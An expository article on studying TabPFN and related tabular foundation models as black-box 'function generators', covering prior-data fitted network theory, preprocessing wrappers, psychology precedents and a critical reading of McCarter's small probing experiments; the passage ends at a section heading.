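# Treating a trained model as a function generator: black-box probing as an alternative to mechanistic interpretation

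## What does it mean to treat a trained model as a function generator?

Some machine-learning models take a whole table of labelled examples as input and return predictions for new cases without further training. A different table gives a different prediction rule. Researchers can therefore study such a model from the outside by choosing small tables whose structure they understand, plotting the model's predictions, and working out from the plots what assumptions it applies to data in general. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (McCarter, 2025), which first appeared as a conference blog post in 2024, takes this approach to TabPFN, a neural network for small tables, and treats the network as a "function approximator generator". The approach is an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model by observing and intervening on its weights and internal activations.

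### A fitted function for every training set

Statistical prediction usually starts with labelled examples, such as flats with their floor areas and prices. An analyst fits one function to them, which predicts a flat's price from its floor area. If the function is a neural network, fitting means making many small changes to its weights, and the analyst can discard the examples afterwards. To predict prices in another city, the analyst has to fit again, which produces another set of weights.

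TabPFN and its relatives take the examples as input and leave the weights unchanged. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary deep learning, which trains a model on the samples of one dataset. TabPFN is trained across millions of datasets and then processes an entire new one, labelled and unlabelled rows together, in a single forward pass (one run through the network's layers). Learning from examples in the input without changing the weights is called in-context learning. The software still has a "fit" command, but in the tutorial that Singer wrote for Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, the command only stores the data.

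Some notation makes the arrangement exact. Let D be the training set, meaning the labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) in the model's input at prediction time. Let x be a query, a new case that needs a label, and let θ be the weights. The data that shaped θ are the pretraining data, and "training set" never refers to them here. Once D and θ are fixed, what remains is a map from queries to predictions, the fitted function:

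f_{D,θ}(x)

This is McCarter's notation. Mathematically, the fitted function is the same sort of object as any other fitted model. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, define the whole model as a function of two arguments, a finite sequence of labelled pairs and a query. They point out that ordinary least squares fits this description too, since it also takes a training set and a query and returns a number. The trained model is unusual because its procedure came from an optimiser, which found θ, whereas statisticians wrote down least squares. With θ frozen, the model is a function generator, meaning a learning algorithm that maps each D to a function f_{D,θ}.

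A researcher can vary any of the three quantities in the formula. Most explanation methods vary x. They keep the fitted function fixed, change one feature of a query, such as the floor area of a flat, and record how the prediction changes, so the result describes one function. Mechanistic interpretability examines θ and the activations inside the network during a forward pass. The approach described here varies D and needs only black-box access, meaning that the researcher chooses inputs and reads outputs but cannot see anything in between. For each D, the researcher sweeps x over a range to draw the whole curve, then moves a training point, duplicates it or flips its label, and draws the curve again. The differences between curves are evidence about how the model turns examples into functions, which varying x under a single D cannot provide.

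Since the object of study is a learning algorithm, the natural comparison is with known learning algorithms on the same D. Three of these reference learners recur in the literature:

- *Least squares* picks the linear function with the smallest sum of squared errors on the training set.
- *Ridge regression* does the same but adds a penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls the coefficients towards zero.
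- *k-nearest neighbour* fits no formula. It finds the k training examples closest to the query and averages their labels, or takes a majority vote if the labels are classes.

If D consists of the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and the query is x = 5, a least-squares line through the origin has slope 2 and predicts 10. Ridge regression with λ = 1 shrinks the slope to 28/15 and predicts about 9.3. Single-nearest-neighbour prediction gives 6, the label of the point at x = 3. Least squares and nearest neighbour both reproduce the three training labels but differ by 4 at the query. This gap comes from each method's inductive bias, its tendency to select some functions over others that fit the training set equally well.

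### How pretraining sets the inductive bias

TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network, or PFN, a type of model that Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced. Pretraining a PFN repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw a data-generating program φ at random. In a simple case that Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe, φ is a small neural network with weights from a normal distribution. TabPFN relies mainly on structural causal models, graphs in which each variable is a function of its parents plus noise.
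2. Run the program to produce a table with feature columns and a label column.
3. Hide the labels of some rows.
4. Feed the remaining labelled rows to the network as D and the other rows as queries. For each query the network outputs a probability distribution over labels, q_θ(y | x, D).
5. Score that distribution by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the hidden label, adjust θ by gradient descent to lower the score, and start again with a new program.

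Singer's tutorial runs the cycle on a small scale. Its programs are random neural networks, its tables have 50 rows and three features, and 100,000 tables take about four minutes on an Apple M4 Max. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) trained the first TabPFN on 18,000 batches of 512 tables, a little over nine million tables, which took 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

Averaged over everything the programs can produce, the score is the pretraining loss:

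ℓ(θ) = E[ −log q_θ(y | x, D) ]

A toy case shows which output minimises the average loss. Suppose there are only two programs, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time, and each is drawn equally often. D is a single flip, heads, and the hidden label is the next flip of the same coin. Four fifths of the synthetic datasets that start with heads come from the first coin, so the fraction in which the next flip is also heads is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The best output is therefore 0.68. Bayes' theorem gives the same number, although the training procedure never applies it.

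The general argument has the same shape. Collect all the synthetic cases that share a given D and x. Within that group the hidden label has some distribution p(y | x, D), and the average loss is the cross-entropy between p and q_θ. Cross-entropy splits into the entropy of p, which θ cannot affect, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q_θ, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Hence

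ℓ(θ) = E[ KL( p(· | x, D), q_θ(· | x, D) ) ] + constant

and the loss reaches its minimum when q_θ equals p. This p is the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

It is the average of all possible programs' predictions, with more weight on programs that are more plausible given D. The "prior" in the name is the distribution φ is drawn from, so the code that generates the synthetic tables is the prior.

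The proof by Müller, Hollmann and colleagues requires a network flexible enough to represent p, and it covers only training sets to which the prior gives some probability. A real network after finite training can at best approximate p. In the 2021 experiments with Gaussian processes, a family of priors with an exact formula for the answer, the network's means and confidence bands were almost indistinguishable from the true ones. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar check on estimation problems, with a prior simple enough that the exact Bayesian estimator can be computed directly. The gap between the transformer and that estimator was small compared with the estimator's own regret, its excess error over a method that knows the true distribution.

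*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) describes PFNs in non-Bayesian terms, as "pre-tuned, but untrained predictors". Pretraining tunes a prediction rule on simulated tasks, and the model then applies that rule to whatever D it is given. The function generator is the same under either interpretation, but the Bayesian one is more useful for probing because researchers can compare the curves with the posterior predictive distribution under a known prior.

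In *Mitra*, Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the synthetic pretraining data produced generators with measurably different learning algorithms. They pretrained separate networks on different kinds of synthetic tables and tested each network on its own kind and on the others'. On tables labelled by ensembles of randomised decision trees, the network pretrained on such tables had an area under the ROC curve of 0.871 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the one pretrained on structural causal models had 0.751. On tables from causal models, the causal-model network did better by a smaller margin, 0.830 to 0.805.

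A poor match between the prior and the data can make predictions much worse. Singer's miniature model equals or beats logistic regression on three classic small datasets, but falls far behind it on a chemistry dataset with 41 columns, many of them skewed counts. Its score on that dataset rises early in pretraining, peaks and then gradually falls, even as the loss on synthetic tables keeps improving. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) notes that the synthetic tables induce an implicit prior over any quantity one might estimate, including quantities the designers had no view about. Such a prior is hard to find by reading the generator code, but probing the trained model is one way to look for it.

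A researcher also has to know what the output represents. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) list three designs for regression in *TabICLv2*. TabPFN versions 2 and 2.5 divide the label range into bins and predict a probability for each, which approximates the full posterior predictive distribution. Mitra minimises squared error, so its output estimates only the mean of that distribution. TabICLv2 predicts 999 quantiles and averages them when a user wants a single number. If D leaves two very different labels about equally likely, the mean falls between them, at a value that may be improbable under the model's own prior.

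### The models

TabPFN is now a family of models. The sizes below come from the technical reports for its two latest main versions, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) and *TabPFN-3* (2026).

| Version | Date | Rows | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million (classification only) |
| 2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million classifier, 11 million regressor |
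| 2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million classifier, 10 million regressor |
| 2.6 | by May 2026 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million classifier, 13 million regressor |
| 3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 at that length; 2,000 at 100,000 rows | 53 million classifier, 58 million regressor |
| 3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million, one model for both tasks |

The row limit for version 2.5 has moved: at its release, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) put it at 50,000.

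Some changes between versions affect what a probe can find. Version 1 represents each row of the table as a unit. Versions 2 to 2.6 represent each cell separately and pass information alternately along rows and columns, and version 3 returns to one vector per row after a compression stage. In a new final step, the version 3 classifier compares the query with every training row and averages the training labels, with weights that depend on the comparison. Prior Labs describes this design as soft nearest-neighbour retrieval. Version 3.5 predicts classes with the same kind of attention over training labels. If version 1 behaves like a nearest-neighbour method, it must have learned to do so in pretraining, whereas some of the resemblance in versions 3 and 3.5 comes from their design.

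According to the model card from Prior Labs, the default classifier in version 2.5 loads weights that were further trained on real data. Its inductive bias therefore reflects more than the synthetic prior, so the posterior predictive distribution under that prior is no longer quite the right target.

TabICLv2 and Mitra are tabular foundation models, pretrained to predict on new tables by in-context learning. TabICLv2, from the French research institute Inria, has about 28 million parameters and was trained on roughly 35 million synthetic tables. Qu and colleagues released the code that generates those tables, which helps researchers compare a fitted function with the prior behind it. They note that the prior of TabPFN version 2 is not open. Mitra, from Amazon, mixes structural causal models with several kinds of decision tree. Its successor, announced in November 2026 in *Mitra-v2* (Kong,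 2026), expands the mixture.

Language models can play the same role. A prompt with pairs of numbers and one unanswered input is a training set with a query, and the completion is a prediction. The definition of f_{D,θ}(x) still applies, but the pretraining data are mostly text that nobody designed as a prior over functions, so there is no known posterior predictive distribution to compare with. Small transformers trained from scratch on random regression problems avoid this difficulty because the experimenter picks the distribution of problems.

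### The network and its wrapper

A user who calls TabPFN rarely gets the output of one forward pass. Around the network sits a wrapper, code that prepares the table in several ways, runs the network on each version and averages the results. If T₁, …, T_M are the preparations, the user gets

F_D(x) = (1/M) Σₘ f_{Tₘ(D),θ}(Tₘ(x))

with any reshuffling of the class labels undone before the average. In version 1, M was 32 in the ensembled setting. Each pass rotated the order of the feature columns and of the class labels, and about half the passes also applied a power transformation to the data. The rotations have a purpose. Column order carries no meaning, yet the output of the version 1 network depends on it, and the average removes much of that dependence.

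Later wrappers did more. For version 3, Prior Labs lists rescaling, clipping, quantile transformations and, in some passes, extra columns from a singular value decomposition, which summarise the main directions of variation in the table. Above 100,000 rows, the wrapper also fits a small tree model to select features for each pass, so the final function depends on a second learning algorithm. Version 3.5 drops the quantile transformations, robust scaling and extra columns, and by default averages eight passes over different permutations. The network now does part of the old preprocessing itself by encoding each value's rank within its column, so "the network alone" covers different operations in versions 3 and 3.5.

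Even the last step of a prediction can alter a curve. The R interface from the tidymodels software project uses eight passes and a softmax temperature of 0.9 by default. The softmax turns the network's raw scores into probabilities, and a temperature below 1 makes them more extreme. With two classes, for example, a probability of 0.80 becomes about 0.82. The model's measured confidence near a training point therefore depends on the temperature as well as the weights.

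F_D is the right function to test for a user who wants to know how the product behaves, but a claim about what pretraining put into θ requires testing f_{D,θ}, with the wrapper off or at least held constant. The choice affects the results in McCarter's plots. Averaging mostly removes the small wiggles in the version 1 curves, and the version 2 curves become bumpy with the default "fingerprint" features, extra inputs that let the network tell duplicate rows apart. Software updates can also change the results. According to the migration notes for Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3*, users should expect slightly different predictions because of changes in the fingerprints, the order of preprocessing steps and the encoding of categories. Prior Labs' package can also load weights from more than one version, so the package name alone does not identify the model. McCarter switches averaging off for most of the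 one-dimensional plots and attributes the original findings to a single checkpoint (one saved file of weights) rather than to TabPFN as a method.

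## Why study the fitted functions instead of the weights?

McCarter began with a dispute over what the first TabPFN's good benchmark scores meant. Some practitioners suspected that the network had overfitted to public datasets. Bojan Tunguz wrote that those datasets were extremely small and very easy to overfit. Valeriy Manokhin wrote that no reasonable person would trust a model trained on millions of synthetic datasets with predictions about human health or finance. McCarter chose not to answer them with theoretical analysis of the pretraining method, tests on another collection of benchmark datasets, or mechanistic interpretation of particular weights or subnetworks. On a conference poster, McCarter wrote that "theoretical guarantees and benchmark results are not enough". McCarter gives no argument against mechanistic analysis, so the case for studying the functions first depends on what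 each approach can deliver.

McCarter's stated justification is that TabPFN with D fixed is a function like any other fitted model, so the ordinary tools for fitted models, such as plots and error measurements, apply to it. But the same is true of a decision tree, so this alone is a weak reason to prefer functions to weights. McCarter also wants to know what statistical knowledge θ contains. A single curve cannot separate the contribution of θ from that of D, so only regularities that persist across many training sets are evidence about θ.

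The theory does not fully describe a trained model, because a real network only approximates the ideal predictor in the proofs, and outsiders often cannot inspect the prior that defines that ideal. In *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026) reviewed the tabular foundation models on a public leaderboard and found that most come with weights but without enough detail to reproduce their pretraining. They could run the original table generators of two models, both versions of TabICL. They approximated two more from published descriptions and had to leave out TabPFN. Even knowing the generator was not enough to predict a model's performance. Models whose synthetic tables more closely resembled the benchmark tables did rank better, but this association mostly disappeared once they removed each model's average resemblance. It therefore mostly reflected differences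 between whole models, which also differ in architecture and training.

Fitted functions can be compared directly across training sets because they take the same queries and return the same kind of label, so a researcher can subtract one from another at every x. Activations under different training sets may lack a common scale. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), a mechanistic study, used probes, which are simple models that estimate a quantity, such as a regression coefficient, from the network's activations. The probes succeeded within a single fit but failed across different fits, which suggests that TabPFN has no fixed internal code for a coefficient.

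### One forward pass per refit

That subtraction is more informative for TabPFN than for an ordinary network. An ordinary network's predictions depend on the training set, on settings such as the learning rate and the number of training steps, and on the random initial weights. If two training sets give different curves, any of these may be responsible. For TabPFN the difference is

f_{D,θ}(x) − f_{D′,θ}(x)

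with the same θ on both sides. Provided the wrapper is off or constant, the change from D to D′ is the only possible cause.

According to McCarter, retraining poses a dilemma. Keeping the training settings fixed for every D doesn't represent how people use such networks, since they normally tune them, but tuning the settings for each D makes it unclear whether the curves show the general inductive bias of the architecture or only the behaviour of an optimally trained network. Hollmann and colleagues faced the same problem in the original TabPFN paper. In an appendix, they compared the functions that TabPFN fits with those of boosted trees and a small neural network, and found TabPFN's rather smooth. They made only qualitative remarks because an absolute comparison would have required tuning the other two models.

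Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, studied the inductive biases of ordinary networks through their predictions, but this took a lot of work. They trained a sampled network on a sampled dataset, recorded its predictions, repeated this many times, and fitted a Gaussian process to the pooled results. In one experiment they trained 20 networks on sums of sine waves and fitted the Gaussian process at several stages of training. It contained a wider range of frequencies as training went on, so which functions the networks favored depended on when the experimenters stopped training. This dependence doesn't arise when a PFN makes predictions, because its weights are frozen.

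The optimiser now exerts its influence through pretraining, which was run once and produced a single θ. McCarter concedes that this is the "flip side" of the advantage and ties the findings to one checkpoint, "epoch_42". Pretraining again with a different random seed might yield different curves, so a claim about the method would require testing several separately pretrained networks.

Checkpoints also go out of date quickly. While *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025) was in revision, the developers released three newer versions of TabPFN. But the probes are easy to repeat, and McCarter reran them on version 2, with noticeably different results. McCarter therefore recommends evaluating specific checkpoints and working out which class of problem each one suits.

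### What users and benchmarks miss

Suppose an analyst has labelled records of patients aged 30 to 70 and must predict the risk for someone aged 80. The predicted risk might continue its trend, level off or drift back towards 50%. The analyst can see which of these happens directly from the fitted function, whereas a description of the attention layers would help only after someone had worked out its consequences for the output. McCarter compares studying fitted functions to the way people get to know a new language model, by trying favourite examples and then changing the wording to see whether a success was brittle or a failure came from the phrasing. Small one-dimensional problems often have no single right answer, so the user learns whether the model's assumptions match their own.

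A user cannot try every training set, but an account of the mechanism can suggest which ones to try. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) worked out how several models turn training labels into predictions, then designed perturbations to exploit each mechanism, and these caused the predicted failures. Someone who only plotted curves might never have thought to try the perturbed training sets.

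Black-box probing transfers easily between models. Versions 1, 2 and 3 of TabPFN represent a table differently, so a finding about a component of one version may have no counterpart in the next. Biloš and colleagues found qualitatively different mechanisms across model families, from an attention-weighted vote over the training labels to a readout based on class means. Curves from all these models can be plotted on the same axes, along with curves from least squares or a human volunteer. The comparison is fair only if the wrappers are treated the same way and the outputs mean the same thing.

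When a model's weights are closed, studying its fitted functions may be the only option. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that for many leading language models, behaviour is the only evidence available outside the company. This reason matters less for tabular models, most of which have downloadable weights.

Benchmarks also need only a model's outputs, but they reduce them to an average. Biloš and colleagues note that tabular models with different architectures have converged in accuracy, and a leaderboard cannot show whether they work in the same way. The ICML position paper *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) states the general problem formally. A score M does not identify a property φ if two systems A and B have M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B). A behavioural test is a further measurement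 that differs whenever φ differs. For tabular models, M could be average accuracy, φ the way a model extrapolates, and the test a plot of predictions beyond the last training point. In one of the paper's examples, a robot controller restricted to full on and full off matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, but such a controller can damage the hardware of a physical robot.

Conversely, plots of a model's fitted functions don't predict its benchmark score. McCarter reports that version 2 behaved worse than version 1 on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, but on handwritten digits with 300 or 1,000 training examples, it ranked in the middle of the methods compared, while version 1 ranked last. McCarter still uses benchmarks to quickly identify methods that are worse than others on every count, which they do well.

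### The precedent in psychology

Psychologists have long studied people as function generators whose weights they cannot read. In a function-learning experiment, people see pairs of values, such as pressure on a pedal and the resulting acceleration, and then predict the second value for new cases. Some psychologists argued that people fit an explicit rule, such as a line or a polynomial. Others argued that people generalise by similarity, expecting nearby inputs to have nearby outputs.

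Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues (2008) showed in *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes* that rule-based and similarity-based accounts can describe the same learner. Suppose one learner assumes that y = b₀ + b₁x, with an independent normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1 on each coefficient. The values at two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ then have covariance 1 + xᵢxⱼ. A second learner has no concept of a line and uses 1 + xᵢxⱼ as a measure of similarity between inputs, which serves as the kernel of a Gaussian process. If both make the same assumption about noise, they make identical predictions from every training set. A researcher can therefore describe a learner's assumptions about functions without deciding how the learner represents them. The result also shows that different computations can produce the same outputs.

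Griffiths and colleagues then built a model with explicit assumptions. Its prior gave probability 0.5 to rising lines, 0.4 to falling lines, 0.09 to quadratics and 0.01 to other smooth curves. They compared its extrapolations with those of people in an earlier experiment. When the true curve was quadratic, the model's predictions correlated with people's at 0.877, compared with 0.470 for a model that allowed only lines. An older psychological model reached 0.961, but only with two parameters tuned for each function.

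Extrapolation is the informative part of such experiments. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *A rational model of function learning*, observe that quite different models can make similar errors between the training points, whereas prior beliefs have more influence on predictions far from them. Benchmark averages can therefore miss differences between models that extrapolation reveals. People favour straight lines far from the data, particularly rising ones through the origin. After people train on a quadratic, their average predictions fall between the true curve and straight lines through the nearest points.

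Lucas and colleagues also describe a 2007 experiment in which each participant's predictions became the next participant's training set. The first participant in each chain was trained on a rising line, a falling line, a U-shape or random points. Whatever the starting data, later participants' answers tended towards a line with slope one and intercept zero, which reflected the participants' shared expectations.

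In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) inferred a kernel directly from people's predictions, instead of following the usual practice of proposing a model and comparing it with people. They first tested the method on an artificial learner. The training points came from a Gaussian process with one kernel, and the learner's predictions came from a Gaussian process with another. The method recovered the learner's kernel, not the one that generated the training data, but it needed several sets of predictions because a single set revealed only the kernel's fast-varying part. They then asked 40 people to extend a sawtooth and a step function. One group continued the sawtooth plausibly, whereas a Gaussian process fitted to the same visible points soon fell back to its prior mean.

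Wilson and colleagues suggested that the same procedure could reverse-engineer any model, such as a deep neural network. In some respects a frozen network is easier to study than a person. People differ from one another and change during the experiment. When 20 participants saw the first curve of a series again at the end, they extended it with more confidence than before. TabPFN retains nothing from earlier training sets, so the order of the probes makes no difference. Many versions also return a whole predictive distribution, whereas psychologists have to reconstruct one from people's individual guesses.

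### Levels of explanation

The psychologists based their justification for this work partly on the ideas of the neuroscientist David Marr. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) distinguishes three levels at which one can explain an information-processing device, using a cash register as the example. The computational level covers what the device computes and why. The register adds because addition fits our expectations about shopping, for instance that the order of the goods should not affect the total. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents numbers (say, as decimal digits) and what procedure it follows (add the last digits first and carry). The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as cogs or transistors. The levels constrain one another only loosely, since many algorithms compute the same sum and many machines can run the same algorithm. Marr thought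 the computational level was critically important and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

A fitted function belongs primarily to Marr's computational level, which describes a system as a mapping from one kind of information to another. Analysis at this level can predict behaviour from the training objective. For example, Ku and colleagues explain that language models learn to predict text, so they should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. When GPT-4 counted letters, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29. The analysis can be much more exact for a PFN, because the ideal output is the posterior predictive distribution under the prior.

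However, research on behaviour and research on internals can both address the middle level of Marr's scheme, that of representations and algorithms. Marr expected behavioural experiments to help identify algorithms, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways near their limits or without critical information. In Marr's own work on stereo vision, such experiments ruled out one proposed algorithm and gave the best support for its successor. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that recent work on the internals of networks also addresses representations and algorithms, as well as implementation. The scheme has critics too. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the boundary between algorithm and implementation, and that some researchers doubt that every behaviour has an explanation in terms of function.

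Marr also held that complete understanding requires all three levels, so studying the fitted curves alone is not enough. Cherep, Singh and Maes accordingly call behavioural and mechanistic work complementary. They say mechanistic analysis can support strong claims about causes inside a system, but those claims are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings. They propose using behavioural tests to find a pattern, then mechanistic work to investigate how the system produces it. They focus mainly on language-model agents, and by their definitions a one-shot predictor like TabPFN is a "static" system. But they add that dissatisfaction with single scores is not confined to agents, and their formal argument about M and φ does not depend on the distinction.

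### From chosen plots to a systematic design

Cherep, Singh and Maes also warn that inspecting a small sample of behaviour is unreliable and prone to confirmation bias. This objection applies to McCarter's method. McCarter chose a handful of training sets by hand, and a reader cannot tell how many others would have produced less interesting or contrary plots.

One training set is enough to refute a universal claim, such as that a model continues every clean alternating pattern. One plot can also show that a behaviour occurs in a particular checkpoint, and anyone with the file can reproduce it. But hand-picked plots cannot show how common the behaviour is, or whether it depends on an incidental choice such as placing the points at −1 and +1.

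To support claims of that kind, researchers need to fix a rule for generating training sets before they see any results. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) adapted the psychologists' approach to do this in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. They drew 200 functions from each of four kernels, two smooth and two rough, with inputs of one to four dimensions. Each language model saw between 0 and 49 examples from a function and predicted the next value. The researchers averaged the errors over all the functions and gave 95% confidence intervals. They also compared the models with two reference learners. Gaussian process regression with the correct kernel gave a practical lower bound on the error, and the expected error of single-nearest-neighbour prediction gave an upper bound for a model that only looks up the closest example. This fixed design lets readers compare an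 odd curve with others drawn from the same known population, and judge its error against the two bounds.

A systematic design also lets researchers test their measure. In the first analysis by Akata and colleagues, a rough kernel best explained the language models' predictions. They then ran the same analysis on Gaussian processes with kernels they had chosen. Predictions from a smooth kernel also scored as much more likely under a rough one, because rough kernels spread their probability more widely. Part of the apparent preference for roughness was therefore an artefact of the measure. After the researchers corrected for this, the language models' predictions were in some cases more likely under smoother kernels.

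## What do small, hand-chosen training sets show?

McCarter's smallest hand-picked training set contains two points. With so few points, a reader can often check the results by working out on paper what the preprocessing and attention layers must do. This is useful because McCarter often puts a guess at the cause next to the curve, and some of these guesses fit the details of the model badly.

### Two points on a line

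The first training set has a red example at x = −1 and a green one at x = +1. Logistic regression on these points would give an S-shaped curve, with the probability of green rising all the way from left to right. In McCarter's plot for version 1, with averaging switched off, the curve bends back beyond each training point, where the model is less certain. The curve also wiggles slightly between the points, and the position where the two colours are equally likely is off-centre.

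The loss of confidence away from the data agrees with Hollmann and colleagues' result on a standard toy problem, where TabPFN's uncertainty was large far from the training points, as it is for a Gaussian process. McCarter's poster calls this "epistemic uncertainty", the kind that comes from a lack of data, but we cannot confirm that from the curve. The model could give green a 70% probability either because it treats labels in that region as noisy or because it treats the rule there as unknown.

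McCarter suggests that the boundary is off-centre because TabPFN has "likely" learned that features are right-skewed, meaning most values are low and a few are very high. The poster omits "likely" and lists "expects right-skewed data" as a finding. The conjecture has some basis in the pretraining data, because Hollmann and colleagues drew some of their synthetic inputs from a Zipfian distribution, which has a long right tail. But they also suspected that exponentially scaled features might be missing from pretraining, so they added a power transformation at prediction time.

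Mirroring the line and swapping the two classes leaves the training set unchanged. A learner that treats left and right alike, and the two classes alike, must therefore give a probability of exactly 0.5 at x = 0. An off-centre boundary means that the network breaks at least one of these symmetries. Skewed features would break the symmetry between left and right, but the network may instead respond differently to class 0 and class 1.

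In McCarter's plots, averaging over passes removes most of the asymmetry along with the wiggle. The passes differ only in column order, class order and the power transformation, so with one column and two classes the wrapper of Hollmann and colleagues has just four distinct passes, however many the user requests. The power transformation has nothing to correct in a column whose two values lie symmetrically about their mean, so only class order can explain the effect of averaging. Averaging over both class orders removes any difference in how the network treats the classes, but it would not remove a learned expectation of right-skewed features. The asymmetry therefore probably comes from the arbitrary numbering of the classes rather than from knowledge about skewed features. Swapping the two labels in a single pass would test this. The boundary should jump to the mirror-image position if class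 order is responsible, and stay where it is if skewness is.

McCarter also looked for a simple formula that would reproduce the curve. The candidates score each training point by its relation to the query and pass the scores through a softmax. None based on dot products or Euclidean distance matched exactly, but one came reasonably close, particularly between the two points. It uses the inverse square root of the distance as the score:

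p(green | x) = exp(1/√|x − 1|) / ( exp(1/√|x − 1|) + exp(1/√|x + 1|) )

This gives about 0.65 at x = 0.5, approaches 1 at the green point and falls to about 0.55 at x = 3, so it has the same bend as the model's curve. McCarter concludes that TabPFN appears to have learned an attention function that outperforms previously known ones on small datasets. The plots don't support that conclusion, because they compare the shapes of curves, not the accuracy of attention functions. The network also has 12 layers with four attention heads each, so there is no single attention function to find.

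### Copied columns and copied rows

In the next probe, each of the two rows contains 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its single feature. McCarter finds that more copies push the probabilities away from 0.5, with diminishing returns, but does not explain why.

Two rows are a poor test of whether the extra confidence is a fault. Once the wrapper has standardised the columns, any two of them are either identical or mirror images, so nothing in D distinguishes 64 copies of one measurement from 64 different measurements that agree. Agreement between different measurements would be a good reason for confidence. Copies add no information, so becoming more confident because of them would be a mistake, one that naive Bayes classifiers make because they count every column as independent evidence.

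Adding columns also changes the scale of the input. Hollmann and colleagues pad every row with zeros to 100 columns and multiply the k real entries by 100/k, so a single feature is multiplied by 100, while each of 64 copies is multiplied by about 1.6. The scaled entries have the same sum in both cases, but they enter the network through different weights, which could alter the curve by itself. A training set with more rows would at least distinguish copied columns from merely correlated ones.

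McCarter then copied rows. With both rows present 4, 16 or 64 times, there was no discernible effect, and the design of the network explains why. In an attention layer, the new representation of a row is a weighted average over the training rows,

Σᵢ exp(sᵢ) vᵢ / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the score of training row i and vᵢ is what it contributes. If every training row occurs m times, both sums grow by a factor of m, which cancels. This happens in every layer. As long as the preprocessing puts the points in the same places, the version 1 network must give the same output for two rows as for 128 rows that repeat them, even if its weights are random. The result is a fact about the architecture and carries no information about what pretraining put into θ.

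A network whose predictions don't change when every training row is repeated the same number of times also departs from the Bayesian ideal. In the earlier example with two coins, one head gives a probability of 0.68 that the next flip is heads, whereas 64 heads in a row would raise it to 0.80. The network would give the same probability in both cases.

Copying only the red row produced the oddest of the one-dimensional results. The probability of red increased for x < 0, as expected, but the probability of green increased for x > 0. McCarter calls this bizarre, especially because copying both the red and green rows had produced no such effect. McCarter leaves open whether the behaviour was optimal for the pretraining data or an artefact of the architecture or training.

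The comparison with the balanced case is less puzzling than it seems, since balanced copying could not have had an effect. Unbalanced copying does change what the network receives, in two ways. It changes the proportions of the classes, and it moves the points, because the wrapper standardises each feature with the mean and standard deviation of the training rows. With m red rows at −1 and one green row at +1, the standardised positions are

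red: −1/√m,  green: √m

For m = 1 these are −1 and +1. For m = 64 they are about −0.13 and 8, so the gap between the colours is four times as wide and the green point is an extreme outlier. Version 1's wrapper also treats outliers separately, which may move the point again. A wider gap could raise or lower the probability of green, depending on how the network uses distance. For instance, the inverse-square-root formula would lower it, while a logistic curve with a fixed slope would raise it.

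The model may also have learned this response. A ratio of 64 to 1 requires at least 65 rows, and 64 matching labels in one place suggest that the labels have little noise, which would make the single green label more credible. To separate these explanations, a researcher could copy the red row while bypassing the wrapper and keeping the points at −1 and +1.

### Alternating labels

McCarter next placed red and green points along the line in three repeating patterns. Version 1 did not follow the patterns between the points or continue them beyond the last point, although a person probably would have continued them. As the number of cycles grew, the predictions drifted towards 0.5 and differed markedly between left and right.

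McCarter's paper reports finding no evidence that TabPFN can detect periodic patterns, while the poster says that it "cannot perform" periodic interpolation or extrapolation. Three patterns from one checkpoint, without averaging, support only the paper's more cautious wording, because TabPFN might still show the ability with other training sets. Zheng, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *From Tables to Signals*, later analysed TabPFN by frequency and found that its effective range was broader than that of standard ReLU networks.

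McCarter also describes the drift towards 0.5 as seemingly suboptimal, but whether it is depends on the prior. Hollmann and colleagues generated each synthetic table from small random networks with one of four activation functions (tanh, leaky ReLU, ELU or the identity). None of these oscillates, and simpler networks are more probable under the prior. Functions that change direction ten times are therefore rare in the training data, while labels that depend on unobserved noise are common. An ideal predictor under such a prior might well treat a long run of alternating labels as noise and predict 0.5. The drift would then be a consequence of the prior rather than a defect of the network, but this is a conjecture, because nobody has calculated what the ideal predictor would do here.

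The drift also shows that version 1 does not follow a single-nearest-neighbour rule in one dimension, since such a rule would reproduce the alternation between the first and last points.

### One point per class

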